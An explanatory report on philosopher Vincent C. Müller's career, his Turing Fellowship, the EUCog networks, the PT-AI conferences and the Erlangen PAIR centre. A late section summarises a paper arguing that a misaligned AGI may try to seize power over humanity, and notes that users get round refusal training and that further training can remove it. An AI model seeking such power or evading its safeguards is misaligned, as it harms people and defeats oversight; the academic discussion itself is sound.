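# Vincent C. Müller's role in European AI ethics and cognitive systems networks

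## Müller's career, his Turing Fellowship and the evidence for his influence

Vincent C. Müller is a German philosopher of artificial intelligence. Philosophers in this field ask what a thinking machine would be, whether one is possible, and how people should build and use today's machines. Müller coordinated two EU-funded networks for researchers on artificial cognitive systems, which are machines that learn from experience and use what they learn flexibly to reach their goals. He held a fellowship at the UK's national institute for AI, and since 2022 he has directed a centre for the philosophy of AI in Erlangen, in southern Germany. He has also sat on international expert groups on AI policy.

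### Posts and research

Müller studied philosophy, with cognitive science, linguistics and history, at Marburg, Hamburg, London and Oxford, and finished his doctorate at Hamburg in 1999. By then he was already teaching at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, where he rose from assistant to full professor and stayed for 21 years. Müller gives these posts and dates in his CV:

| Years | Post | Institution |
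|---|---|---|
| 1998–2019 | Professor | Anatolia College/ACT, Thessaloniki |
| 2005–06 | Stanley J. Seeger Fellow | Princeton University |
| 2011–15 | James Martin Research Fellow | University of Oxford |
| 2016–22 | University Academic Fellow | University of Leeds |
| 2018–22 | Turing Fellow | Alan Turing Institute, London |
| 2019–22 | Professor | Eindhoven University of Technology |
| since 2022 | Humboldt Professor, director of the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research (PAIR) | University of Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) |

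Müller's posts at Princeton and Oxford and his first years at Leeds all fell within his time at Thessaloniki, and he kept the Leeds post after Eindhoven made him a professor. Other records differ slightly. The Humboldt Foundation's *Vincent C. Müller*, a profile for the award that took him to Erlangen, dates his departure from Oxford to 2014 and lists Leeds among his visiting posts. Eindhoven University of Technology lists him as a Senior Research Fellow at Leeds until 1 June 2022, the month he started in Erlangen. He remains an unpaid visiting professor at Eindhoven.

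Müller's theoretical work is mostly on computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computing, and on related questions: what makes a state digital, whether everything in nature computes, and whether a body's shape can do some of the computing for a brain. His work on ethics covers robots, surveillance and privacy, AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and the risks of AI that reaches human level. He wrote the entry on the ethics of AI and robotics in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, and the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research's *Prof. Dr. Vincent Cornelius Müller* lists a second edition for 2026. He also organises the conference series "Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence" (PT-AI) and co-edits the journal *Philosophy of AI*.

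### The Turing Fellowship

The Alan Turing Institute is a charity, and the research council EPSRC pays its core costs. According to EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the institute began in 2015 as the UK's national institute for data science and took on AI in 2017. Five universities founded it, and by 2018 it had thirteen university partners, including Leeds, which joined later.

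Turing Fellows were academics employed elsewhere. Queen Mary University of London's *Turing Institute announces 46 new fellows from Queen Mary* describes them as senior academics who spend a portion of their time at the institute. The title is easily confused with two others, neither of which Müller held. Turing Research Fellows were independent researchers who worked at the institute, and the UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* are a separate scheme in which each holder has a named research project.

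The University of Leeds' *Researchers secure Fellowships with The Alan Turing Institute* lists Müller, of the School of Philosophy, among 24 new fellows from Leeds appointed for two years. The Alan Turing Institute (2021) later reported that more than 300 fellows had renewed for a further 12 months. The next round began in October 2021. According to the University of Southampton's *Turing Fellows Research Call 2021* (2021), these fellowships lasted 12 months, carried no funding and were open only to people employed at one of the thirteen partners. If Müller was a fellow into 2022, as his CV states, he presumably went through the initial term, the extension and the new round.

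Müller also needed his Leeds post to hold the Turing Fellowship. The Turing Institute's partners were all British, so his Eindhoven professorship would not have qualified him in 2021. In Eindhoven's record, the fellowship and the Leeds post both end on 1 June 2022, although the Alan Turing Institute (2023) offered that year's fellows an extension to March 2023. The title most likely lapsed when he left Leeds. Eindhoven's start date for the fellowship, September 2019, appears to be a mistake, since the Humboldt Foundation and Müller both give 2018 and the Leeds announcement fits the intake of autumn 2018.

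There is little evidence of what Müller did as a Turing Fellow. *The Alan Turing Institute*, by the Leeds Institute for Data Analytics, reviews what the 24 Leeds fellows did in 2019/20. It covers population models, police demand, Covid-19 data, a workshop on a deprived estate in Bradford and three new interest groups, and it names twelve of the fellows, but not Müller. This is weak evidence that he was inactive, because a data analytics institute compiled the review and a philosopher's work could easily have fallen outside its scope. His own CV is further evidence, since none of the thirteen main projects he lists there is a Turing project. The work most closely connected to the fellowship is a Leeds doctoral thesis on bias and fairness in data science, which he supervised with Mark Gilthorpe, another of the 24. A Chilean state scholarship funded it, and its only link to the institute is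 the two supervisors' titles as fellows.

The institute produced influential work on AI ethics in those years. EPSRC's reviewers record that a dozen government departments put its 2019 ethics guidance into practice, and that in 2020 it issued widely cited guidance on explaining decisions made with AI. The title of Turing Fellow is not enough to credit Müller with any of this work. In its report for 2020–21, the institute describes a public policy programme with over 75 researchers and names David Leslie as its ethics lead.

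The Humboldt Foundation's profile nevertheless says that Müller enjoys a very high reputation among computer scientists, and cites as proof that he is "one of the few people outside of informatics" to become a Turing Fellow. The lists of fellows from the time contradict this. Of the 24 Leeds fellows, three were in the School of Computing. Geography and mathematics had four each, and there were fellows in law, psychology, transport studies and cancer research. Queen Mary had a larger technical contingent, with 20 of its 46 fellows in electronic engineering and computer science. Across the two universities, about a third of the fellows were in computing, even counting the electronic engineers. The University of Bristol's 30 fellows came from fields that included veterinary science and the arts, and Newcastle University's *Newcastle academics announced as Fellows of the Alan Turing Institute*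 (2018) lists the director of a centre for ageing among its twelve.

If "informatics" is read loosely to cover anyone who works with large amounts of data, many of the geographers and epidemiologists count as insiders and Müller looks unusual again. That reading leaves a narrower claim, which the University of Leeds' *Dr Mueller elected Turing Fellow* had already made when it called him "one of the very few philosophers" at the institute. This is plausible, since he was the only fellow from a philosophy department on the Leeds list and Queen Mary's list has none. The institute's published figures cannot settle it, because they break the fellows down by sex, age, ethnicity and disability but not by discipline.

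Nor was the title rare. The institute counted about 350 fellows for 2018–20 and 430 for 2021/22. For a later version of the scheme, the Leeds Institute for Data Analytics' *Turing Fellows and Researchers* lists the benefits as access to the London premises, events, travel money, the chance to run an interest group and "a recognised title". EPSRC's reviewers, who thought well of the research and poorly of the governance, asked the institute in 2023 to define what a visiting or aligned member was. (The institute has had a rough time since. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports calls to wind it down, and then a midterm review that found "positive progress". Müller had left by then.)

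Several biographies still call Müller a Turing Fellow. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Vincent C. Müller* does so, contradicting the university's own research database. So do *Vincent Mueller*, from the Dutch federation of technical universities 4TU, and *Prof. Vincent C. Müller*, from FAU, his current employer. These biographies look out of date, since the 4TU and FAU pages also still place him at Leeds. His CV and his centre's own page, which both give 2022 as the end of the fellowship, are the better sources.

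### What the evidence can show

Müller's Turing Fellowship was a real post, but it is almost no evidence of influence, and the same caution applies to the rest of his record. A person can hold a post and do little with it, or use it to produce many papers, conferences and trained students without anyone acting on the work. Influence here means that other people did something they would not otherwise have done, such as a researcher taking up a new problem or an official changing a clause in a guideline. It is hard to show that they would not have done it anyway, because ideas in AI ethics tend to have many advocates at once.

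The gap between holding a post and having influence is easiest to overlook with advisory posts. The OECD's online listing, *Vincent Müller*, places him in its Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability and connects him with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative. The listing is good evidence because it comes from the OECD itself, and it shows that he had access to people who write policy. It does not show that they took his advice, or that he gave any in a particular meeting. Showing that would require minutes, or successive drafts with his comments between them.

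Policy texts are better evidence of influence. If Müller publishes a recommendation and an official document later cites it or adopts its wording, the connection can be traced. But many such texts have a long list of signatories, which makes it hard to say whose idea a sentence was. Their content also overlaps heavily, so a call for transparent and accountable AI could have reached a ministry from dozens of sources.

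In 2025 the International Association for Computing and Philosophy gave Müller its Covey Award for "a substantial record of innovative research". This is a judgement by people in his own specialism and is not evidence of his influence on engineers or governments. The Humboldt Professorship is more significant because it is a grant as well as a prize, and the grant can have effects of its own by paying for staff. This German award funds a university to bring a leading researcher from abroad into a permanent chair, and the university has to nominate the candidate, as FAU did with Müller. The accompanying profile is largely about the future, though. The foundation writes that Müller "is invited to" build up PAIR and is "called upon" to connect philosophers with engineers, industry and public administration. These hopes date from before he started, so they do not show whether he met them. The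 same profile contains the remark about the Turing Fellows, so its account of the past also needs checking.

Citations do show that other people have at least mentioned Müller's work. He reports more than 1.5 citations a day, or around 550 a year, and the older Eindhoven page gives more than one a day. He gives no database or date for either figure. A bigger problem is that an author may cite an encyclopedia entry in an opening paragraph just to show that a topic exists, without having learned anything from it. Identifying the citations that reflect more than this would require reading the citing papers.

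Grant records are the firmest evidence of who paid, how much, for what and between which dates. Müller's totals for the money he brought to his institutions are less firm because he reports them himself. They are about €3.9 million in the 4TU biography, €9.8 million on the older Eindhoven page and about €12 million in the current CV. The first is close to the sum of the local shares of the five projects on the same page. The latest is harder to reconstruct. One way to reach roughly €12 million is to leave out the two biggest consortia on the CV, then count the €1.5 million that FAU added to the Humboldt money and the full €2.5 million of a project that was due to run until 2023 but ended in 2021. He may have added it up differently. Grant income measures what funders were prepared to pay for in advance, and a project can spend its money properly without having any influence.

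This caution applies especially to the two grants he coordinated from Thessaloniki, for the networks EUCogII and EUCogIII. Each was a coordination action, an EU grant that pays for meetings, exchanges and shared resources among researchers but not for the research itself. Such a network has no experiments or theorems of its own, only members, events and proceedings. In his list of publications, Müller says that the association that grew out of the networks had about 1,000 members and that its 2016 conference in Vienna accepted 43 of 49 submissions as papers or posters. Such figures show that researchers had a place to meet and used it, but with an acceptance rate near 90 per cent, they do not show that the organisers steered anyone's research. Evidence of that would have to come from collaborations or lines of work that began at the meetings, and members may well have credited those to the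 research grants that paid for them.

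## The EUCog networks: project records and what they produced

Müller coordinated the network as EUCogII and EUCogIII but did not start it. When he applied for the first grant, the European Commission was already funding a range of separate projects on artificial cognitive systems. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, a network was also needed because the field suffered from "fragmentation and the lack of a clear agenda". The network would get researchers to step back from their daily work, talk to people outside their sub-field and clarify the aims and methods needed for coherent research and funding. This diagnosis probably came from the applicants, since CORDIS descriptions are normally taken from the grant proposal, but the Commission agreed with it enough to fund the network.

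### Three grants

The first network, euCognition, ran from January 2006 to December 2008. Its coordinator was in Genoa, according to CORDIS, and TU Wien's *European Network for the Advancement of Artificial Cognitive systems* lists partners, including one company, in Hamburg, Skövde, Bochum, Dublin and elsewhere. The partners wanted to use workshops, courses, staff exchanges and a shared website to get more out of projects that the Commission already funded.

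Müller took over with EUCogII, which he ran from Anatolia College in Thessaloniki. Hamburg, Skövde and Bochum stayed on, and Groningen, Zurich, Sussex and the University of the Balearic Islands joined. All of them continued into EUCogIII, and TU Wien, which was not in EUCogII, rejoined.

| | EUCogII | EUCogIII |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in project records | 1 February 2009 – 31 January 2012 | 1 November 2011 – 31 December 2014 |
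| Dates in Müller's CV | 2009–2011 | 2012–2014 |
| Grant in project records | €1,908,337 | €1,996,165 |
| Grant in Müller's CV | €1.8 million | €2 million |
| Anatolia College's share, from the CV | €1.7 million | €1.64 million |

The exact sums come from *Faculty Research*, a page on the website of ACT, the college that ran the grants. Müller gives about €100,000 less for EUCogII. He also rounds the dates to calendar years, so the two grants look consecutive, although they overlapped by three months. ACT calls the €1,908,337 a total budget, but *EUCogII*, a copy of the CORDIS entry on an Italian-language website, gives it as the EU's share of a total cost of €2,838,210. The partners had to cover the remaining €930,000 or so, presumably in overheads and staff time. ACT also counts eight partners in EUCogIII, whereas TU Wien's *EUCogIII* lists eight besides TU Wien.

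These differences are small. The last row of the table matters more because it shows that most of the money stayed in Thessaloniki. That would be a very uneven split for a research grant with eight or nine partners, but it makes sense for a coordination action, where one office can book the meetings and travel. This split also put Müller's college in charge of most of the spending.

The two grants had different aims. EUCogII had four strands of work: a map of the state of the art, a set of challenges for the field, education, and events. For EUCogIII, CORDIS lists outreach, "bridges" to related communities, education and online resources, plus academic coordination and management, but no map or challenges. EUCogIII's applicants wrote that, unlike its predecessor, it would concentrate on showing others what the field had to offer, especially in robotics and other industries.

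Before the project began, EUCogII's target was about 30 events with over 1,000 participants in three years. Far fewer events are easy to document. These include workshops in Cortona (2009), Rapperswil (2011) and Oxford (2012), and a philosophy conference in Thessaloniki that the network sponsored. Summer schools, members' meetings and exchanges would have added to the total, so 30 is plausible but unconfirmed.

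EUCog described itself as a network of nearly 900 researchers and offered to fund workshops, faculty exchanges and members' trips to academic events. In an interview with Mazur (2013), in *Robots and the 1%*, Müller guessed that this was about 20 per cent of the field's researchers in Europe, and he put the Commission's spending on the field at €80 million a year. The network cost the Commission around €630,000 a year, so it enrolled perhaps a fifth of the field for less than 1 per cent of that spending. Membership may not have meant much, though, since the network invited anyone doing relevant research to join and the travel money was a good reason to do so.

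### The challenges for the field

EUCogII's applicants had promised challenges that would give research a direction and "a measure of its success". Gomila and Müller (2012) presented these in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, drawing on the three workshops, talks at the network's plenary meetings and their own views of the field. Antoni Gomila worked at the University of the Balearic Islands, one of the network's partners.

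Gomila and Müller decided early on against a contest. Robotics already had several, such as the driverless-car challenges of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and RoboCup, a football tournament for robots. They objected that contests reward success at a task, which a team can achieve without anyone understanding cognition better. A RoboCup team, for example, can tune its robots to the pitch, the ball and the rules, but that tuning will not help a robot in a kitchen. Gomila and Müller call this "design to the test". They also rejected a list of separate problems like the one David Hilbert drew up for mathematics, because the parts of cognition depend on one another. And they did not want an agenda based on one school of thought, because other schools might not accept it.

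Gomila and Müller's objection to contests is good, but it proves less than they needed. In the autumn of 2012, while the journal was still handling their paper, a neural network won ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, by a wide margin. Much of AI research soon turned to that method. Gomila and Müller could reply that a machine can label photographs very well without anyone learning how cognition works, which was their point. Still, contests have an advantage over their alternative because everybody can see who won.

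Their alternative starts from their definition of a cognitive system, which sets three conditions, all of them necessary: learning from individual experience, flexible use of the knowledge, and goals of the system's own. An ordinary thermostat meets none of them: it has learned nothing, it responds to a given temperature in the same way every time, and somebody else chose the temperature. (A newer thermostat that picks up a household's habits does learn, but it can use the knowledge only to switch the heating on and off, and the goal is still the owner's.)

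A robot might explore a building, map it, and use the map to find another route when a door is locked. Such a robot learns from its own experience and can apply what it knows in a situation nobody prepared it for. The third condition, that its goals be its own, is harder to meet. If the robot only delivers parcels where a person sends it, then on a strict reading it is not a cognitive system. Gomila and Müller are less strict later in the paper. They write that autonomy comes in degrees, from goals imposed from outside, through a choice among preset goals, to the development of new ones, and they accept that any definition has borderline cases. But they also thought a full agent, able to sustain itself and generate new behaviour, was "still very far from current technology", so many robots of the time would have been borderline cases or would not have qualified at all.

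Gomila and Müller's definition has a diplomatic advantage, since two camps in the field could both work with it. One held that cognition is computation that needs a body, and the other tied cognition much more closely to life. The definition does not count every living thing as cognitive, since reflexes do not qualify, and it does not rule out machines in advance.

From the definition they derive six areas with 30 numbered measures of progress:

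| Area | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with an uncertain world | 7 | Moving from virtual to real environments |
| Learning from experience | 4 | Finding analogies between different domains |
| Understanding knowledge | 4 | Getting from patterns in data to regularities in the environment |
| Using knowledge flexibly | 7 | Relying on quick rules of thumb that suit the context |
| Autonomy | 3 | Developing new goals |
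| Social cognitive systems | 5 | Getting from imitation to cooperation and joint action |

EUCogII got a direction for research but only part of the promised measure of success, because few of the 30 are measures with a unit or a pass mark. The first comes close, since a system does better on it by coping with more variation in lighting, distance, size and time. For the flexible use of knowledge, however, Gomila and Müller admit that they cannot set clear milestones yet, and they mostly list promising lines of research. One is the dynamic field approach, in which control emerges from activation spread over a field, without a central decision-maker. Endorsing it is in some tension with their wish not to take sides between research programmes. They also concede that another measure, on how a system's internal states should guide its movements, looks more like a requirement for its architecture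 than a scale.

Ethics is not one of the six areas, but it comes up in two of them. The first is the flexible use of knowledge. A system that acts flexibly in an uncertain world may have to do things that its designers cannot predict. Engineers want robust and reliable machines because they have to guarantee safety, which Gomila and Müller call "the principal engineer's command". A care robot that lifts every patient in the same way is easier to certify, but it cannot adjust when a patient slips. Gomila and Müller describe this conflict but do not resolve it. Müller seems to favor flexibility, since another article he published in 2012 has the subtitle "Less control, more flexibility and better interaction".

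The second is social robots. Gomila and Müller write that as robots interact more autonomously with people, they need some kind of "moral control" to guarantee that the interaction does not turn against the human. They suggest modelling moral emotions, because they consider emotional capacity the basis of moral understanding. This is a research programme for cognitive scientists, and it does not help anyone decide who is liable when a robot injures someone or whether some robots should be prohibited.

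### The Sussex meeting and PT-AI

EUCogIII devoted its fourth members' conference, held at the University of Sussex on 23 and 24 October 2013, to ethics. Müller organised it with Ron Chrisley, who directed the university's centre for cognitive science. According to EUCog's *23-24 October 2013* (2013), they wanted members and outsiders to discuss how the members' work might affect jobs, healthcare, the military and people's idea of themselves. In *robotsandyou help drive the discussion on the ethics of cognitive systems*, Chrisley invited the public to comment beforehand.

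Engineers had a practical reason to take an interest, because cognitive systems projects now had to go through an ethics assessment. Tony Prescott of the University of Sheffield opened the meeting with a talk on the Commission's changing view of science. According to EUCog, he left open whether the assessment is just a hurdle or can lead to better research. The meeting also covered privacy, and EUCog's *Privacy and Cognitive Systems* quotes one member, Joanna Bryson, calling for legislation. Paul Bello, representing the US military, described its policy on drones and autonomous systems. According to EUCog's summary, he argued that such systems need a model of blame to understand what others think of their choices. A satellite talk, listed by the University of Sussex's *Centre for Cognitive Science (COGS)*, covered experiments in which robots protested against people's commands on ethical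 grounds. People tended to take the protests seriously, apparently regardless of whether the robot looked human.

The keynote by Alan Winfield, a roboticist from Bristol, is the closest thing to evidence that an engineer changed his mind. Two years earlier he had written in a book that robots cannot be ethical. Winfield (2013) explains that he now thinks engineers could build a robot that is at least minimally ethical, which raises the question of whether they have a duty to do so. But he had changed his mind before he arrived, and he had been giving talks on robot ethics for several years. The network did usefully give him an audience of other researchers, but nobody seems to have recorded whether any of them later designed a system differently.

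EUCog also supported philosophy through PT-AI, Müller's conference series. *Report for “The Reasoner”* (Müller 2011) lists EUCogII among the six sponsors of the first conference, which Müller held at his own college in Thessaloniki in October 2011. According to the call for papers, the conference would "try to set" the agenda for the theory of AI in the years ahead. The conference led to a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* and a 415-page book, which, according to PT-AI, is downloaded about 15,000 times a year.

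It is uncertain how many engineers PT-AI reached. In *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, AI Impacts judges from the list of speakers that the 2011 conference had a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others. But Müller has described the participants as mostly theory-minded people who do no technical work. Both can be true, since many computer scientists are theorists. PT-AI probably brought philosophy to these theorists more than to people who build robots.

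The series continued after the grants ended. EUCog co-sponsored the second conference, in Oxford in 2013, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a keynote. The Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *6th Conference on “Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence” (PhAI 2025)* lists later ones in Leeds (2017), Gothenburg (2021), Erlangen (2023) and Amsterdam (2025), and the website already has pages for 2027. Müller had a post in Thessaloniki, Oxford, Leeds and Erlangen when each hosted the conference, which suggests that the series depends on him much more than it did on EUCog.

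PT-AI also provided one of the four samples for a survey on the future of AI that Müller ran in 2012 and 2013 with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports replies from 43 of the 88 participants in PT-AI 2011 (49 per cent), 72 of 111 participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (65 per cent), 26 of about 250 members of the Greek AI association (10 per cent) and 29 of the 100 most cited authors in AI (29 per cent). In total, 170 of 549 people replied (31 per cent), and two-thirds of them had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. People who thought the question misguided could decline, as did Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at PT-AI. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom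 pressed 28 of the people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to settle whether the sample was skewed. They said that their aim was to "gauge the perception", and the survey can show what these respondents believed at the time and how the groups differed, but not what AI researchers in general believed. Its best-known result, an even chance by 2040 of machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, matches the median of the artificial general intelligence group. The medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050.

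### The society after the grants

EUCogIII's funding ended in December 2014, and the network became an association, the European Society for Cognitive Systems, with Müller as its chair. He organised its 2015 meeting in Barcelona with Jordi Vallverdú (International Society for Presence Research, *Call*, 2015). In 2016 the association had about 1,000 members, slightly more than the network had when the EU was paying for travel. Chrisley, Müller and colleagues (2017) report in *Proceedings of EUCognition 2016* that, after double-blind review for the Vienna conference that December, they accepted 18 submissions (37 per cent) as papers and others as posters.

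A Vienna paper by David Vernon and Markus Vincze bears directly on the conflict between flexibility and safety. It presents a survey, from a separate EU project, of what thirteen industrial developers and their customers wanted from a cognitive robot. Safe, reliable and transparent operation came first on their list of eleven abilities. The robot would set intermediate goals within the tasks its users gave it and defer to their preferences in all but exceptional cases. Ideally, it would also stop working if someone deliberately tried to misuse it. The developers wanted robots that learn and adapt, and even a form of moral control, but they saw little need for a machine to have its own goals, which Gomila and Müller had made part of the definition.

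The last well-documented meeting took place in Zürich on 23 and 24 November 2017, and Hafez (2017) reports that two researchers from Hamburg took part. The only later records are notices. The newest dated items on the EUCog news page, from 15 March 2019, advertise jobs in human-robot interaction. The EUCog mailing list is still online and open to anyone. Müller's CV still lists his presidency of the society as a current post, though it is hard to tell what the job has involved since the Zürich meeting.

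## The Humboldt Professorship and the Erlangen centre: money, people and research

The Humboldt Professorship let Müller hire researchers, whereas the EUCog grants had paid for them to meet. FAU announced in November 2021 that the Humboldt Foundation had selected him. He was FAU's eighth successful nominee and was still negotiating his terms, according to its *Prof. Dr. Vincent C. Müller receives most prestigious international research prize*. He started in June 2022. The foundation gave €3.5 million, and the University of Leeds' *Dr Vincent C. Müller receives multi-million academic award* puts FAU's own contribution at about €1.5 million. The foundation made 16 such awards that year, across all disciplines.

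### What the foundation and FAU promised

The Humboldt Foundation and FAU wanted PAIR to become the university's hub for AI philosophy, with links to industry and public administration. The foundation expected cooperation on trustworthy AI with the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits, an applied research institute in Erlangen. FAU's *Alexander von Humboldt professorship in the name of human-centered AI* reports that, at the time of the prize ceremony in May 2023, Müller intended to finish a handbook on the philosophy of AI and a book on whether machines can think.

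PAIR is active, so the foundation and FAU got their centre. Evidence of the Fraunhofer cooperation is much harder to find. PAIR's *Funded Projects* lists eleven grants and names no Fraunhofer institute, though two institutes in the same town can work together without a joint grant. The Fraunhofer Society's publications database includes *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2026), a volume he edited for Springer, but a catalogue entry is not evidence of cooperation with PAIR.

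Links with engineers are easier to document, though many involve one colleague, the FAU computer scientist Andreas Maier. He led an ethics sub-project, with Müller as co-investigator, in a €13.5 million programme on AI in recycling. Miriam Gorr, a philosopher at PAIR, worked on it. Maier and Müller also take part in a new master's degree in AI in biomedicine, and Maier has spoken at PAIR's seminar on the idea of an AI singularity. The main evidence of links with public administration is a set of seven recommendations that Müller and other Humboldt Professors sent to the German government.

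### Money and people

PAIR's list of grants gives a good picture of where its money comes from:

| Grant | Term | Money at FAU | Who leads or takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humboldt Professorship | 2022–27 | €3.5 million, plus about €1.5 million from FAU | Müller |
| Five projects on pain, psychedelics, the senses and a philosophy journal | 2023–27 | about €1.1 million | Sascha Fink |
| Ethics of AI in recycling | 2022–25 | €273,000 | Maier, with Müller |
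| Master's in AI in biomedicine | 2025–32 | about €250,000 at PAIR | Müller and others |
| AI in the cultural sector (Norway) | 2025–28 | €22,000 | Müller as co-investigator |
| Conversational AI (Australia) | 2022–26 | A$15,000 | Müller as co-investigator |
| Cluster "Transforming Human Rights" | 2025–32 | about €32 million for the whole cluster | Müller as a principal investigator |

Fink, who was PAIR's director of research, raised about twice as much for FAU as all the other projects brought in together, excluding the Humboldt money and the cluster. Most of his projects are about the mind and have little to do with AI. He has since moved to the University of Cologne but still works with PAIR on the pain project. All five of his grants end by 2027.

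The human rights cluster is by far the biggest sum in the table, but it funds the whole cluster, and PAIR gives no figure for its own share. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of research, approved the cluster on 22 May 2025. FAU's *Transforming Human Rights* (2025) puts the funding at around €30 million over seven years, plus €7 million for strategic investments. According to FAU (2025), the researchers will study how human rights are changing under pressure from autocracy, digital technology and environmental crises. Müller takes part in the cluster but does not lead it; its spokespersons are Katrin Kinzelbach, who works on human rights politics, and Markus Krajewski, an international lawyer. His CV dates the project from 2026 and PAIR dates it from 2025, presumably because the CV counts from the start of work and PAIR from the award.

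PAIR has shrunk. Around 2025, it had 14 core members, including seven research fellows and four doctoral students. By mid-2026, its *Team* page listed eight academics (Müller, four fellows and three doctoral students) and two assistants. Müller's CV still lists six post-docs and six pre-docs, and PAIR's February 2026 advertisement, *PhD in Ethics of AI*, mentioned "a dozen researchers". Those figures are either out of date or include affiliates. The advertisement also offered two more doctoral posts starting by October 2026, which would bring the number of academics to ten if PAIR filled both and nobody left.

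The staff work on a wide range of subjects. Björn Lundgren, the senior fellow, writes on privacy, self-driving cars and the methods of AI ethics. Hadeel Naeem asks how people can use AI responsibly to gain knowledge, and Ian Robertson compares learning from an AI with learning from a human expert. Gorr's doctoral work was on whether intelligent machines could have interests that people ought to respect. According to PAIR's *Doctoral Researchers*, the students' topics include human autonomy, the EU's AI policies and the concepts behind claims about AI risk. Anthony Seaboyer, an external doctoral student who teaches at Canada's Royal Military College, studies how governments use AI to influence public opinion.

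PAIR's *Visiting Fellows & Academic Visitors* lists another 19 people over the four terms from summer 2025 to winter 2026/27, from places as far apart as Memphis, Beijing and São Paulo. In the weekly seminar's first winter, 2023/24, nearly all the speakers were PAIR's own people. For winter 2026/27, PAIR scheduled thirteen talks, twelve of them by outside speakers, including six from other German universities. (One of those six talks later fell through.) PAIR has also run workshops on human dignity, mental health, AI agents and gaps in responsibility. This is decent evidence that PAIR has become a meeting place for philosophers of AI, which is the main sense of "hub". It is weaker evidence of a bridge to engineering, since only a few computer scientists have given talks.

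### Two arguments about AI risk

Leonard Dung was a research fellow at PAIR in 2023–24 and is now at Bochum and affiliated with the centre. Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum is one of the centre's doctoral students. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that making AI do what people want may be dangerous in itself. Müller is not an author of the paper.

They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a future AI that pursues goals and outdoes humans at virtually every intellectual task. An AGI is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They argue that a misaligned AGI may well try to take control of humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would instead give that power to the people who control it, who could use it to set up a dictatorship. A misaligned AGI would be much less useful to a would-be dictator,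 since it would not stick to his plan. Reducing the risk of an AI takeover therefore seems to increase the risk of dictatorship, and vice versa.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the objection that an AGI might have no overall goal, only a bundle of habits learned in training. They reply that planning is so useful that anything worth calling AGI would be able to do it, and that some of the habits might involve seeking power. They accept, however, that such a system could be less dangerous than a single-minded one. The same goes for a system with limited goals, because a goal such as having fun tonight takes much less power than maximising pleasure, which might take all the power available.

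The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that the danger of misuse follows from the meaning of "aligned", since an aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject this argument, although it would support their own conclusion. They point out that an AGI could instead be aligned with everyone whose interests count morally, which would leave no outsiders for it to harm on its owners' behalf. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a coup. Whether the two dangers trade off therefore depends on the methods developers use.

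One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers then train the original model to score well with the second one. This makes the model more helpful, including to users who want help with a pathogen. Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. Another method, representation engineering, changes a model's internal activity directly. Developers can use it to increase or decrease a model's honesty. Anyone with enough access to a model can use either method to give it worse goals.

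Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment methods probably do make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they call the matter speculative. They put more hope in governance and in models that resist manipulation. Outside risk assessments, clear liability and less racing between developers should reduce the dangers of both misalignment and misuse.

I think their case is weakest in its baseline, an AI that nobody can steer. Compared with that, any alignment helps the misuser.

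But companies do not sell AI that nobody can steer. They choose between a helpful model that refuses dangerous requests and one that does not, and training a model to refuse is itself an alignment method. On that comparison, some alignment work reduces misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung partly allow for this when they call refusal training a counterweight. Their conclusion therefore holds better for methods that make a model easier to control than for alignment as a whole.

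Dung's earlier paper, *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* (Dung 2023), is about harm to AI systems. It starts from the possibility that people will build systems that can suffer. PAIR explains in its summary that software is easy to copy, so one suffering system could become a huge number of them.

Dung wants a policy that does good, tells people what to do, is feasible, and fits what people actually know. Dung objects to the obvious policy of doing more science until someone can tell which systems suffer, because it either assumes knowledge that nobody has or asks for something infeasible. People therefore also need an ethical rule for acting while they are still deeply uncertain. One candidate is to maximise expected value, which means weighting each outcome by its probability. On that rule, a 1 per cent chance that a million copies suffer counts as much as the certain suffering of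 10,000. But nobody knows whether the right figure is 1 per cent or a thousandth of that. Dung supports a hybrid of expected value and deliberation, which is a reasonable response to the uncertainty but leaves much of the decision to whoever deliberates.

PAIR's share of the credit for this paper is also uncertain, because Dung joined in 2023, the year it came out, and may have done much of the work before he arrived. The 2025 paper appeared after he had left, although his co-author was still there.

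### The society, the journal and the handbook

The participants in Müller's conference series met in Erlangen in December 2023 and founded a formal organisation for it, the Society for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence. Müller chairs the society, and Robertson runs its mailing list. It has no membership fees and little bureaucracy. Guido Löhr, Müller's former post-doc, organised the 2025 conference at his university in Amsterdam with Müller and Robertson.

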